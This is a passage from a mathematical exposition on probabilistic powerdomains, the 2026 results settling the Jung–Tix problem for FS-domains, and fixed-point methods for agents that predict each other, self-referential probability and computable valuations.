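If we add a bottom state and put the unassigned mass there, the three states become the four-point diamond. The diamond is bounded-complete, but the set of probability valuations on it is not. This set is not an L-domain either. L-domains are another cartesian closed class, in which any two elements below a third have a least upper bound among the elements below the third. All the upper bounds in the example lie below δ(⊤), and the same argument shows that none of them is least.

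### RB-domains and FS-domains

One of the two remaining candidates was the category of RB-domains. In an RB-domain, the identity function is the supremum of a directed family of Scott-continuous functions that each take only finitely many values. The interval domain is an RB-domain. For each n, we can move the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up to multiples of 1/2ⁿ, which leaves finitely many intervals.

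FS-domains satisfy a weaker condition than RB-domains. The identity function on an FS-domain is the supremum of a directed family of Scott-continuous functions f, each with a finite set M such that, for every state x, some m in M satisfies f(x) ⊑ m ⊑ x. For example, on the domain of lower bounds from 0 to 1, the function f that subtracts 0.1, stopping at 0, takes infinitely many values, but the multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 1 can serve as M because at least one always lies between f(x) and x. Every RB-domain is an FS-domain, and both classes are cartesian closed.

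Gordon Plotkin claimed in 1982 that the probabilistic powerdomain of an RB-domain is also an RB-domain, and S. Graham published a proof in 1988. The proof rounds the mass at each state down to a multiple of 1/n. Jung and Tix found in 1998 that this rounding is not monotone. For example, with two states, ⊥ below ⊤, and n = 10, a mass of 0.12 on ⊥ rounds down to 0.1. Moving half of that mass to ⊤ makes the valuation larger, but each state then has mass 0.06, which rounds down to 0, so the rounded valuation becomes smaller.

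For finite trees, Jung and Tix repaired the argument by rounding down the total mass of each branch, meaning a state together with everything above it. In the example, the branch at ⊥ has mass 0.12 before and after the move, so it rounds to 0.1 both times. The repair fails in the diamond, where the branches overlap. Suppose 0 and 1 each have mass 0.05, and ⊤ has mass 0.06. The branches at 0 and 1 each have mass 0.11, which rounds to 0.1. The branch at ⊤ rounds to 0, and the total, 0.16, rounds to 0.1. The rounded valuation would therefore have mass 0.1 on each of 0 and 1, and −0.1 on ⊥.

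Jung and Tix also proved that the valuations on a finite tree turned upside down form an FS-domain, but they could not settle the question for all finite orders, a gap they called "annoying and almost embarrassing". The question of whether some cartesian closed category of continuous domains is closed under the probabilistic powerdomain became known as the Jung–Tix problem. Goubault-Larrecq and Jung still listed it as open in *QRB QFS and the probabilistic powerdomain* (2014).

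### The results of 2026

RB-domains cannot solve the Jung–Tix problem, whatever way of rounding is used. In July 2026, Chen, Kou and Lyu proved in *Characterizing finite posets whose probabilistic powerdomain are RB-domains* that the probability valuations on a finite order form an RB-domain if and only if the order has a least element and its diagram, which joins each state to those immediately above it, is a tree. The diamond's diagram contains a cycle, so its probability valuations do not form an RB-domain.

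The obstruction comes from the geometry of moving mass upward. In a tree, moving mass one step up changes the mass of only one branch, so we can round the branches separately. The diamond has four states, ⊥, 0, 1 and ⊤, and four one-step moves, but the valuations of total mass 1 on it form a space of only three dimensions. Moving mass from ⊥ to ⊤ through 0 has the same effect as moving it through 1. The upward directions therefore form a pyramid with a square base, which no set of independent quantities can describe.

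*A note on probabilistic powerdomains, RB-domains, and bc-domains* (Chen, 2026) extended the classification to all dcpos. The probability valuations on a dcpo form an RB-domain exactly when they form a bounded-complete domain with a bottom, and both happen exactly when the dcpo has a least element and no two incomparable states lie below a third. The valuations therefore do not form an RB-domain if the dcpo contains Jones's shape. The domain of finite and infinite strings does not contain it, because any two initial segments of the same sequence are comparable. The interval domain does, because two incomparable intervals that overlap both lie below their intersection, so even its valuations, which represent distributions of a real number, do not form an RB-domain.

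This result did not end the search, because Chen, Kou and Lyu (2026), in *FS-domains are not always RB-domains*, had just shown that some FS-domains are not RB-domains, settling a question open since 1990. Their example is the domain of closed discs in the plane, ordered by reverse inclusion, with the whole plane as bottom. Goubault-Larrecq (2026), in *FS≠RB*, explains that the upward directions in this domain form a round cone, and that the proof shows that monotone functions with finitely many values cannot come arbitrarily close to the identity. On a line, closed discs are intervals, whose two ends can be rounded separately. Abbadini (2026), in *Formal squares over the unit square separate FS-domains from RB-domains*, gave a second example using squares, where the cone is a square-based pyramid.

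#### A class built from finite lists of probabilities

In August 2026, Chen, Kou and Lyu's *Finite-valuation approximable structures* gave the first positive answer. The paper first proves that the valuations of total mass at most 1 on any finite order form an FS-domain. Its approximating functions reduce a valuation by removing mass at an equal rate from each of the highest states that still have any.

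The rate at which a state loses mass has to depend on its position in the order. Suppose one valuation puts mass 1 on ⊥ and a second, which lies above it, puts mass 1/2 on each of true and false. If every state lost mass at the same rate, the second valuation would lose mass twice as fast and would soon fail to lie above the first. The construction therefore removes mass from lower states much faster. Here the rates are 16 at ⊥ and 1 at each of true and false, so after time 0.01 the total masses are 0.84 and 0.98, and the second valuation still lies above the first.

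Finite separation requires a finite set of valuations such that, for each valuation, some member of the set lies between the worn-down version and the original. Graham's rounding provides these members. Every open set with mass left after time t has lost at least t, while rounding on a fine enough grid removes less than t, so the rounded valuation lies between the two. The rounding is not monotone, but it doesn't need to be, because the definition of an FS-domain only requires that the finite set contain a suitable member for each valuation.

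A domain is finite-valuation approximable when its identity function is the supremum of an increasing sequence of functions that each factor through the valuations on a finite order. Such a function maps a state to a finite list of probabilities, then maps the list to a state at or below the original. Replacing the valuations with the finite orders themselves gives the definition of RB-domains with a countable basis. Chen and colleagues prove that the class of finite-valuation approximable domains is cartesian closed and closed under valuations, whether the total mass is 1 or at most 1. These domains are all FS-domains with a countable basis, and they include every bounded-complete domain with a countable basis.

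The class does not include every finite domain with a bottom. One exception has five states: ⊥ at the bottom, a and b above it, and c and d each above both a and b. If this domain belonged to the class, we could encode its states as valuations on some finite order and decode them continuously. The encodings of c and d both lie above those of a and b, and so does every weighted average of them. Decoding must send each average to c or d, since these are the only states above both a and b. As the weights shift gradually from c to d, the decoded state would have to jump from one to the other, which a continuous function cannot do. However, the domain of valuations on the five states does belong to the class, and it includes a point valuation for each state.

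#### All FS-domains with a bottom

The August paper left open whether the probabilistic powerdomain of every FS-domain is an FS-domain. In October, Xi, Shen and Zhao (2026) proved in *Probabilistic Powerdomains of Pointed FS-Domains Are FS-Domains* that it is whenever the FS-domain has a bottom, again for total mass 1 and for total mass at most 1. For total mass 1, the bottom is necessary. Without ⊥, there are infinitely many distributions of total mass 1 on true and false, and each has nothing below it but itself, so no finite set can separate a function from the identity.

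Xi and colleagues start their proof from an approximating function f on the original domain. The finite set that separates f from the identity also sorts the domain's states into finitely many cells. They push the mass in each cell down by applying f twice, then multiply it by a weight that falls to 0 when little mass lies in that cell and the cells above it. The weights discard small masses, which makes a finite set of separating valuations possible. But mass that moves up may enter a cell with a lower weight, which could lower the result. To prevent this, they add enough mass at a fixed state for each cell to make up for the loss, while keeping the result below the original valuation.

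The August theorem shows that a suitable class exists, and the October theorem shows that a particular, much older class, the FS-domains, is suitable. Since FS-domains with a bottom were already known to be cartesian closed, the October theorem also gives a second proof that a suitable class exists. No larger class of continuous domains with a bottom that contains them is cartesian closed.

| Class | Closed under function spaces | Closed under valuations |
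|---|---|---|
| All dcpos | yes | yes |
| Continuous domains | no | yes |
| Bounded-complete domains | yes | no |
| RB-domains | yes | no |
| Finite-valuation approximable domains | yes | yes |
| FS-domains with a bottom | yes | yes |

So the belief about programs held by the reasoner with the unknown device is the limit of simple valuations, each a finite list of weighted partial programs. Her beliefs about coin-tossing programs and about other people's methods of learning are also limits of simple valuations. The theorems do not establish how long the lists must be for a given accuracy.

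### Random variables in place of distributions

Before 2026, researchers who needed both constructions changed the setting. Di Gianantonio and Edalat replaced distributions with random variables. A random variable is a function from a fixed source of randomness, such as an endless sequence of fair coin tosses, to the domain of outcomes. The random variables with values in a bounded-complete domain form another bounded-complete domain, because we can combine them separately for each coin sequence.

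In Jones's example, each pair of random variables has a least upper bound because the coin sequences specify the dependence that the distributions omit. Let the first variable be 0 when the first toss is heads and ⊥ otherwise, so that its distribution puts 1/2 on state 0. If the second variable is 1 on heads and ⊥ on tails, the least upper bound of the two is ⊤ on heads and ⊥ on tails. If the second variable is instead 1 on tails and ⊥ on heads, the least upper bound is 0 on heads and 1 on tails.

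The disadvantage is that many random variables have the same distribution. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Monad Structures on Topological Spaces Comprising Mislove's Random Variables*, describe how Di Gianantonio and Edalat deal with this by equipping each countably based bounded-complete domain with a relation that specifies which elements count as equivalent. These enriched domains form a cartesian closed category. The relation is essential for representing beliefs, because a reasoner who gives an event probability 1/2 doesn't usually have a particular coin in mind.

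Other researchers enlarged the class of spaces. Topological domains form a cartesian closed class and have their own constructions of probability, which agree with the classical one on continuous domains with a bottom and a countable basis. Goubault-Larrecq tried quasi-continuous domains, which use finite sets of states for approximation where continuous domains use single states. He found a class of them that the probability construction preserves, but that class is not cartesian closed. *Domains XII* reports that Jung and four colleagues ruled out this approach by proving that every cartesian closed class of quasi-continuous domains consists entirely of continuous ones.

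### The order of sampling

Goubault-Larrecq has argued that the problem never stood in the way of giving programs a meaning, because plain dcpos are closed under both constructions. With Jia and Théron, he used them to interpret a statistical language with functions as inputs and continuous distributions. One difficulty with plain dcpos concerns commutativity, the principle that the order of independent samples does not matter. If a reasoner draws a program from μ and an input from ν, the expected value of a payoff h should be the same whichever she draws first:

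∫ (∫ h(x, y) dν(y)) dμ(x) = ∫ (∫ h(x, y) dμ(x)) dν(y)

For simple valuations, both sides are finite sums of the same terms. If program A has probability 0.3 and input 0 has probability 0.4, the pair has probability 0.12 in either order. On continuous domains every valuation is a directed supremum of simple ones, and the integral preserves such suprema, so the equation holds for all valuations on these domains. On other dcpos some valuations may not be limits of simple ones, and this proof does not apply to them.

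The usual remedy is to admit only the minimal valuations, which on a dcpo form the smallest collection that contains the simple valuations and is closed under directed suprema. *A Denotational Product Construction for Temporal Verification of Effectful Higher-Order Programs* (2025) uses them because they are commutative on every dcpo. Commutativity holds for simple valuations and directed suprema preserve it, so it holds for all minimal valuations. On a continuous domain, every valuation is minimal, so this restriction excludes none.

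Models based on random variables need not be commutative, meaning that the order of sampling can matter. Zhou and Li show this for a version in which a machine tosses coins and may stop after finitely many tosses. The record of tosses differs depending on whether the program or the input is drawn first, even when the resulting pairs have the same distribution.

Plain dcpos with minimal valuations are therefore enough for defining what a program means, but not for explaining how a reasoner builds up beliefs, because simple valuations on a dcpo may put their mass on states that nothing approximates, such as the common limit of the two chains that never meet. In FS-domains with a bottom, the states have approximations, and so do the valuations and functions built from them.

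## Agents that model one another

Ana wants to estimate the probability that Ben will accept an offer, but Ben will see her estimate before he decides. If she estimates p, he will accept with probability f(p). Her estimate is correct only if p = f(p), that is, if p is a fixed point of f. The same circularity arises whenever two agents predict each other, since what each should believe depends on what the other believes. Domain theory approaches this circularity by starting with no information and applying f repeatedly.

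### Kleene's theorem

Kleene's fixed-point theorem, named after the American logician Stephen Kleene, concerns a Scott-continuous function f from a dcpo with a bottom to itself. It states that f has a least fixed point, which is the supremum of

⊥, f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), …

The proof starts from ⊥ ⊑ f(⊥), which holds because ⊥ lies below everything. Applying f repeatedly to both sides shows that the sequence is a chain. Let s be its supremum. By continuity, f(s) is the supremum of f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), …, which is the same chain without its first member, so f(s) = s. If x is any other fixed point, then ⊥ ⊑ x, so f(⊥) ⊑ f(x) = x. Repeating this step shows that every member of the chain lies below x, so s does too. The argument that s lies below x needs only f(x) ⊑ x.

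To apply the theorem to Ana, we extend f to intervals by sending each interval to the range of values that f takes on it. Suppose that f(p) = p/2 + 1/4. Starting from [0, 1], Ana gets

[0, 1] ⊑ [1/4, 3/4] ⊑ [3/8, 5/8] ⊑ [7/16, 9/16] ⊑ …

The width halves each time, and the supremum is [1/2, 1/2]. Ana has computed a probability that Ben's rule had already fixed, without learning anything new about him. If Ben's probability instead falls as her estimate rises, with f(p) = 3/4 − p/2, she gets the same intervals. The direction of his reaction does not matter here, because in both cases his probability changes by half as much as her estimate.

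Now suppose that Ben reacts at full strength and does the opposite of what Ana predicts, so that f(p) = 1 − p. This function maps [0, 1] to itself, so Ana's interval never narrows, even though f has a single exact fixed point, 1/2. The least fixed point lies below all the others, so it contains every exact solution, but it can also contain many other values.

Abramsky and Jung also prove that the map from a function to its least fixed point is itself Scott-continuous, so rough information about Ben's rule gives rough information about the result. If Ana knows only that his probability lies between p/2 + 0.2 and p/2 + 0.3, her intervals converge to [0.4, 0.6]. If she narrows the constants to 0.24 and 0.26, they converge to [0.48, 0.52].

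### Mixed equilibria and small chances

Ben could also be a sharper contrarian, who always accepts if Ana's estimate is below 1/2, always refuses if it is above 1/2, and is indifferent if it is exactly 1/2. He is then like a player in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. His rule sends intervals below 1/2 to [1, 1], intervals above 1/2 to [0, 0], and intervals that contain 1/2 to [0, 1]. The only fixed point is [0, 1], since even [1/2, 1/2] goes to [0, 1].

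Game theory nevertheless gives the answer 1/2. In a mixed equilibrium, players randomise and none can gain by changing strategy. At an estimate of 1/2, Ben is willing to accept with any probability, including 1/2. In the information order, this condition is f(x) ⊑ x, which both [1/2, 1/2] and [0, 1] meet. By the last step of the proof above, iteration finds the least x that meets the condition, whereas the mixed equilibrium is a maximal one. The usual proof that such maximal solutions exist relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which gives no way to build a solution up from no information or to choose among several.

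Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, also give 1/2. A program can ask the oracle whether some program, possibly one that uses the same oracle, outputs "yes" with probability greater than q. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below q, but it may randomise if the two are equal. Suppose Ben asks whether he will accept with probability greater than 1/2, and accepts exactly when the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, Ben accepts with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, so 1 − r would be 0, which is a contradiction. If 1 − r were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, so 1 − r would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So r = 1/2, and Ben accepts half of the time.

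No program can match the oracle in every case. If Ben has to read Ana's estimate digit by digit, he can never establish that it is exactly 1/2, so he keeps asking for another digit. The interval [0, 1] describes this outcome correctly.

An agent can sometimes avoid an uninformative fixed point by acting, with a small probability, without simulating the other agent. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld discusses his work on games in which players submit programs that choose their actions. If each program runs the other and copies its action, then f(p) = p, the simulations never end, and the least fixed point is [0, 1]. One of the programs he studied cooperates with a small probability ε without running the other program, and otherwise copies the other's action, so f(p) = ε + (1 − ε)p. With ε = 0.1, the lower bounds are 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, … and exceed 0.99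 after 44 rounds. The least fixed point is [1, 1], and both programs cooperate.

Neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Suppose each player either cooperates, which gives the other player 3, or takes 1 instead. If Ana's program cooperates with probability q, Ben's cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9q, so her expected payoff is 3(0.1 + 0.9q) + (1 − q) = 1.3 + 1.7q. This is highest at q = 1.

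### Policies that take policies as inputs

So far Ben has reacted to a number. If he and Ana instead react to each other's whole policies, then each policy is a function that takes policies as inputs. No set of policies can include every such function. Suppose each policy t gives an answer t(u), "accept" or "refuse", to every policy u. Let g be the function that gives each t the opposite of t(t), the answer that t gives to itself. If some policy e behaved like g, then e(e) would be its own opposite, which is impossible. Scott met the same obstacle with the untyped lambda calculus.

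*Recursive Types via Domain Theory* (Topos Institute, 2023) explains that sets have too many functions between them for this purpose and that domains have fewer. If we add "no answer" (⊥) below "accept" and "refuse", a monotone version of "opposite" must send ⊥ to ⊥, because its value at ⊥ has to lie below both of the other values. The argument then no longer leads to a contradiction. It shows only that e(e) = ⊥, an uninformative fixed point, which means that the contrarian never answers when it faces itself.

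This removes the obstacle, but the space of policies still has to be built. Let V be the domain {⊥, accept, refuse}. A policy will be either a plain action or a rule that takes the other agent's policy and returns a new policy, so we want a domain D with

D ≅ [D → D] ⊕ V.

Here ≅ means that the two sides have the same structure, and ⊕ joins two domains at their bottoms. (If the agents have different kinds of policy, we solve A ≅ [B → A] ⊕ V and B ≅ [A → B] ⊕ V together in the same way.)

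We start with a domain D₀ that contains only ⊥ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The only function from D₀ to itself sends ⊥ to ⊥, so D₁ is V. There are 11 monotone functions from D₁ to itself. Nine send ⊥ to ⊥ and give any of three replies to each action, and the other two each return one fixed action whatever the input. Joining them to V gives D₂ 13 states, which include "copy the other's action" and "do the opposite".

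Each stage must embed in the next. An embedding–projection pair between domains D and E consists of Scott-continuous functions e from D to E and p from E to D, where p(e(d)) = d for every d and e(p(x)) ⊑ x for every x. E then contains a copy of D, and p gives the best approximation in D to each state of E. The projection from D₂ to D₁ keeps the actions and sends every rule to ⊥, because D₁ has no rules. The projection from D₃ to D₂ keeps a rule's replies to plain actions, except that it substitutes ⊥ for any reply that is itself a rule, and it drops the rule's replies to other rules.

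The bilimit of these stages consists of all sequences (d₀, d₁, d₂, …) in which each dₙ is the projection of dₙ₊₁. Each sequence describes one policy in increasing detail. Applying the right-hand side of the equation to the bilimit gives the bilimit of D₁, D₂, D₃, …, which is the same because only the first stage is missing. The bilimit is therefore a solution. This is Kleene's argument applied to spaces instead of states, with the one-point domain replacing ⊥, embeddings replacing ⊑, and the bilimit replacing the supremum.

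The fixed point of a domain equation can be uninformative too. If we solve D ≅ [D → D] by starting from a one-point domain, every stage of the construction has one point, and the solution contains only a policy that does nothing. To get a useful solution, we have to start with a larger domain or, as here, add actions to the equation.

### Games about the rules of games

In *Some economic applications of Scott domains*, Vassilakis (1992) used this method to resolve a regress in economics. Suppose two players divide a dollar by announcing claims at the same time, and both get nothing if the claims total more than a dollar. Every division is an equilibrium, so the players may expect different ones. If one expects an even split and claims 1/2, but the other expects 2/3 and claims it, they both get nothing. Each therefore has a reason to propose a procedure for choosing a division. But the choice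 of procedure affects who gets what, so each also has a reason to propose a procedure for choosing procedures, and so on. Vassilakis reports that the economist Vincent Crawford had noticed this regress and considered it intractable.

Vassilakis defines a map F that turns each game g into a larger game. In F(g), each player proposes a mechanism, meaning a probability distribution over recommended actions for both players, and adopts a Scott-continuous rule for responding to the two recommendations that he receives. If the players have strategy spaces A₁ and A₂ in g, player 1's space in F(g) is

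Δ(A₁ × A₂) × [A₁ × A₁ → A₁],

where Δ(X) is the domain of probability distributions on X. An old strategy becomes a new one that recommends ⊥ and ignores all recommendations. The bilimit of g, F(g), F(F(g)), … is a "universal game" that F leaves unchanged, so a proposal about how to choose procedures is already a strategy inside it.

The construction needs repair because Vassilakis relies on Graham's theorem that the probability distributions on a countably based RB-domain form another RB-domain, and the results of 2026 refute that theorem. FS-domains with a bottom have the closure property that the proof needs, but the rest of the argument would have to be checked for them. The universal game also does not determine how anyone will play, because it usually has several equilibria. Vassilakis left open which procedures would prevail, even for the simplest games.

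### Orders of strategic reasoning

The same tools suggest a hierarchy of agents who reason about one another's reasoning. Let A₀ be the set of actions, and let

Aₙ₊₁ = [ΔAₙ → ΔAₙ].

A first-order agent turns a belief about the opponent's action into a mixed action of its own. A second-order agent turns a belief about which first-order agent it faces into a choice of first-order agent to play as. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A cautious zeroth-order driver always swerves. A first-order driver goes straight if he expects the other to swerve. A second-order driver who knows that she faces a first-order driver commits to going straight, and the first-order driver swerves.

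An agent that reasons at a higher order can also extract concessions. In the game where each player either gives the other 3 or takes 1, suppose Ana commits to giving with 0.4 times the probability that Ben gives. If Ben gives with probability q, he expects 3 × 0.4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 0.2q, so he does best by always giving. He then expects 1.2 and Ana expects 3.6, whereas each would get 3 if both always gave.

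When agents a and b of the same order meet, they need beliefs c and d about each other that satisfy c = a(d) and d = b(c). We then draw an agent of the next lower order from each belief and repeat until only actions remain. If several pairs of beliefs satisfy these equations, the worst pair gives a lower bound on the expected payoff.

The hierarchy is a sketch, and several parts lack proofs. It needs solutions c and d that are maximal, as the mixed equilibrium is, rather than just the least ones. Higher-order agents may have to solve for fixed points themselves to predict how lower-order agents will play, and it is unclear whether they can do so continuously. They cannot even pick the best action continuously when two are tied.

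The hierarchy should also have a limit A ≅ [ΔA → ΔA], which would contain agents of infinite order. If we start from one point, this equation gives only one point, since the only distribution on a single state is certainty. Starting from the actions also fails, because the projection back to A₀ would not be continuous. Certainty of "accept" is the limit of distributions that put 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … on "accept" and the remainder on ⊥, and the projection would have to return ⊥ for each of these but "accept" for their limit. The equation A ≅ [ΔA → ΔA] ⊕ V avoids both problems by listing the actions separately. If A is built from FS-domains with a bottom, every stage has finite approximations.

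Iteration also requires a least belief to start from, and ordinary distributions don't include one, because no complete distribution lies below another. One way around this is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, the one closest to uniform, among those that satisfy p = f(p). If f(p) = p, this rule gives 1/2, but if f(p) = 0.001 + 0.999p, the only solution is 1. A reasoner who knows Ben's rule to only two decimal places cannot tell these cases apart, and might later have to withdraw an answer of 1/2. The least fixed points in the two cases are the intervals [0, 1] and [1, 1], and a reasoner who moves from the first to the second only narrows the interval, without withdrawing anything.

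Convex sets of distributions do have a least element, the set of all distributions. Starting from this set, we can repeatedly replace the current set K with the smallest closed convex set that contains f(p) for every p in K. For two outcomes, this is the interval calculation that Ana used. Inframeasures also have a least element and can replace Δ in equations like those above.

### Sentences about their own probability

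Circularity can also arise without an opponent, when an agent reasons about her own beliefs. Let π be the sentence "the probability of π is less than 1/2", and suppose that an agent always knows her own probabilities. If she gives π a probability below 1/2, she knows π is true and should give it 1. If she gives it 1/2 or more, she knows it is false and should give it 0.

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, argues against banning such sentences, because ordinary speech can produce them by accident. In her example, a candidate named Smith remarks that he has little confidence in whatever the next Prime Minister says that day. If Smith wins, his remark is about itself.

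Her construction adapts the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1975 construction for truth. Each possible world has a probability distribution over worlds that represents what the agent would believe there. At the start, no sentence has a truth value at any world. At each stage, "φ has probability at least α" becomes true at a world if the agent there gives probability at least α to the worlds where φ is already true. It becomes false if the agent gives probability greater than 1 − α to the worlds where φ is already false. For example, suppose the agent gives probability 1/3 to each of three worlds, and φ is true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. Then "at least 0.3" is true, "at least 0.7" is false and "at least 0.5" is undecided. The probability of φ has the range [1/3, 2/3].

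Sentences that eventually rest on ordinary facts get exact probabilities. Suppose an urn holds equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls, and the agent learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. "The ball is blue" gets probability 1/2, and at the next stage "the probability that the ball is blue is 1/2" gets probability 1. The liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", never gets a truth value and keeps the range [0, 1], as does π.

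The rule from one stage to the next is monotone, since it adds truth values and never changes them, but it is not Scott-continuous. Consider the list "0 = 0", "'0 = 0' is true", "'"0 = 0" is true' is true" and so on. Each sentence becomes true at some finite stage, but "every sentence on the list is true" does not. The construction must therefore continue beyond the finite stages. It still reaches a least fixed point, because every monotone function on a dcpo with a bottom has one, as Abramsky and Jung note. However, this fixed point is no longer the limit of a finite reasoner's successive beliefs.

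The ranges also do not come from a set of ordinary distributions. Every distribution in such a set would give probability 1 to "the liar is true or it is not", but Campbell-Moore points out that the ranges give this sentence a lower probability of 0, because neither half ever gets a truth value. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) handles self-reference differently and keeps classical logic.

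### Should a rational agent believe the least fixed point?

The least fixed point is arguably the rational belief, because its construction starts with no assumptions and never excludes an exact belief that would be consistent. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) discusses several cases that test this claim.

The claim holds up well in Bowen's Probabilistic Liar, a proposition that is true if and only if the agent's credence in it is below 0.5. This case is like the sharp contrarian, except that the proposition is definitely false at exactly 0.5, so no exact credence is stable. Bowen argues that the agent should suspend judgment, and represents this by a set of credences instead of a single number. The least fixed point, [0, 1], is such a set. It gives little guidance for action, since an agent who values bets by their worst case would pay nothing for a bet on the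 proposition or against it. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, suggests that an agent should not bet with her credences at all in this case.

Bowen shows that the problem returns if a proposition refers to the set of credences itself. For example, let β be true exactly when the agent's lowest credence in β is below 1/2. If her set of credences in β is [0, 1], then β is true, and if she knows her own attitude, she should move to [1, 1]. But then β is false, and she should move to [0, 0]. This update rule is not monotone, so Kleene's theorem does not apply. Bowen answers that it should be indeterminate which set of credences the agent has, and gives the same answer when the problem recurs at higher levels.

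In another case, James has to jump across a chasm in the Alps, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Here f(p) = p, so every credence is correct, and [0, 1] accurately represents the fact that the set-up favours none of them. But the information order leaves out James's obvious practical reason to be certain that he will make it.

The claim is weakest when Alice is up for promotion and her boss dislikes confidence, so that her chance is 1 − x if her credence is x. The only credence that matches the chance is 1/2, which Alice can find with a line of algebra, but the least fixed point is [0, 1]. Iteration misses the answer because it treats the credence that goes into the rule and the chance that comes out as separate unknowns, each somewhere in [0, 1]. Alice can avoid this by averaging the two before she iterates. The equation x = (x + (1 − x))/2 has the same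 solution as x = 1 − x, but its right-hand side is always 1/2, so iteration reaches [1/2, 1/2] in one step. Two equations with the same solutions can therefore have different least fixed points, so the least fixed point depends on how an agent reasons, and a better method may give her a more precise answer.

Kripke's theory suggests a less cautious rule. *Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) describes "intrinsic" fixed points, which conflict with no other fixed point. "This sentence is true" can consistently be true or false, so no intrinsic fixed point gives it a truth value. In Alice's case, the fixed points are the intervals [q, 1 − q]. They all contain 1/2, so she can adopt [1/2, 1/2], which conflicts with none of them. In James's case, every exact credence is a fixed point that conflicts with the other exact credences, so only [0, 1] is intrinsic. The rule changes nothing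 for the Probabilistic Liar, whose only fixed point is [0, 1].

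## Computable probability

Ana could compute her least fixed point because each round of her calculation was simple arithmetic. Many other probabilities are left-computable (also called lower semicomputable) but not computable, meaning that a program can print lower bounds that converge to the exact value, but no program can print upper bounds that do. The difference matters for valuations because they assign probabilities to open sets, and finite information can confirm that a state is in an open set but can't always confirm that it is outside the set.

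### A halting probability

Suppose a universal machine, which can run every program, reads its program from tosses of a fair coin, one binary digit per toss. It stops reading when the program is complete, so no complete program is an initial segment of another. A particular program of n digits comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability that the machine eventually halts is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that halt. Gregory Chaitin introduced this number in 1975 and called it Ω.

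Running all programs in parallel gives lower bounds on Ω. If programs 0 and 110 have halted so far, Ω is at least 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625.

No program can compute Ω, for the same reason that no program can compute h, the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which program n halts. The first n binary digits of Ω would be enough to determine which programs of up to n digits halt.

A belief about whether the machine halts is a valuation on a domain with two states, ⊥ and "halted" above it. It assigns the halting probability Ω to "halted" and 1 − Ω to ⊥. This valuation is a computable element of its domain even though Ω is not a computable number, because approximating the valuation requires only lower bounds on Ω. A lower bound above 0.6 is enough to justify paying 0.6 for a bet that pays 1 if the machine halts, but setting a safe price for selling that bet requires an upper bound.

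### Listing true lower bounds

A valuation ν on an effectively given domain is computable when a program can list the simple valuations way below it. Equivalently, in terms of probabilities, a program can list every true statement of the form "ν(U) > q", where q is a rational number and U is a basic open set. A basic open set is a finite union of sets ↟b, where ↟b is the set of states that have the basis element b way below them.

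Suppose a program lists these statements. By Kirch's criterion, which Di Gianantonio and Edalat use for valuations of any total mass, a simple valuation with rational masses is way below ν when a particular finite set of these statements is true. A second program can therefore list the simple valuation once every statement in that set has appeared.

Conversely, suppose a program lists the simple valuations way below ν. It can calculate the mass that each one assigns to U, because it can decide whether b ≪ d for basis elements b and d. Whenever this mass exceeds q, the program prints "ν(U) > q". This is true because ν assigns U at least as much mass as the simple valuation does. The program eventually prints every true statement of this form because ν is the supremum of the simple valuations way below it.

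The basic open sets used to define a computable valuation have to include finite unions of the sets ↟b. Suppose each of two safety checks on a device passes with probability 1/2, and both pass with probability Ω/2. These probabilities all have computable lower bounds that converge to them. But at least one check passes with probability 1 − Ω/2, and computable lower bounds converging to this number would give computable upper bounds converging to Ω, which do not exist. So a program can list the true lower bounds for each set ↟b separately even when the valuation is not computable.

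*Computable Random Variables and Conditioning* (2021) gives the general reason for starting from lower bounds. We can approximate an open set from inside, so we can expect to find better and better lower bounds on its probability, but the probability of an arbitrary Borel set is generally not computable. In *Computability of probability measures and Martin-Löf randomness over metric spaces*, Hoyrup and Rojas (2007) prove that a program can also approximate the expected value of a bet with a nonnegative payoff from below, if it can approximate the payoff and the probabilities of open sets from below.

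### Upper bounds from a known total

Suppose the outcomes are infinite binary sequences. The basic events have the form "the sequence begins with w", and the complement of such an event is a finite union of events of the same form. For example, a sequence that does not begin with 00 must begin with 01, 10 or 11.

Suppose a program has found lower bounds of 0.2 for the probability of the string 00, 0.15 for 01, 0.3 for 10 and 0.25 for 11. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of 00 is at most 1 − 0.15 − 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.3. The interval [0.2, 0.3] has width 0.1, which is the amount by which the four lower bounds fall short of 1, and the intervals for the other three strings have the same width. As the lower bounds converge to the probabilities, this width shrinks to 0. So a program that can approximate all the probabilities from below can also compute them. Schröder and Simpson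 prove this result in *Representing Probability Measures using Probabilistic Processes* (2006) and note that it depends on the total being 1.

On other spaces, a total of 1 may not be enough to make the probability of an event computable. For example, the complement of the event "greater than 1/2" in [0, 1] includes 1/2 itself, which may have positive probability. Suppose a distribution puts mass 1/2ⁿ, for each n, at 1/2 + 1/2ᵗ if program n halts after t steps, and at exactly 1/2 if it never halts. This distribution is computable, because running program n for long enough gives the position of its mass to within any desired error. But the probability of "greater than 1/2" is h, the sum of 1/2ⁿ over the programs that halt, which no program can compute. Hoyrup and Rojas point out that the probabilities of rational intervals are all computable if no single number has positive probability, because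 the endpoints of an interval then have probability 0.

Upper bounds also fail when an unknown amount of mass never reaches an answer. In the halting-machine example, the total mass is 1, but the only open set that contains ⊥ is the whole domain. A program can never confirm that any particular part of the mass will stay on ⊥, so it cannot subtract that part from 1.

### Semimeasures as valuations

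Suppose that a random process prints binary digits and may stop at any point. Let ν(x) be the probability that its output begins with the finite string x. After x, the output continues with 0, continues with 1 or stops, so

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1).

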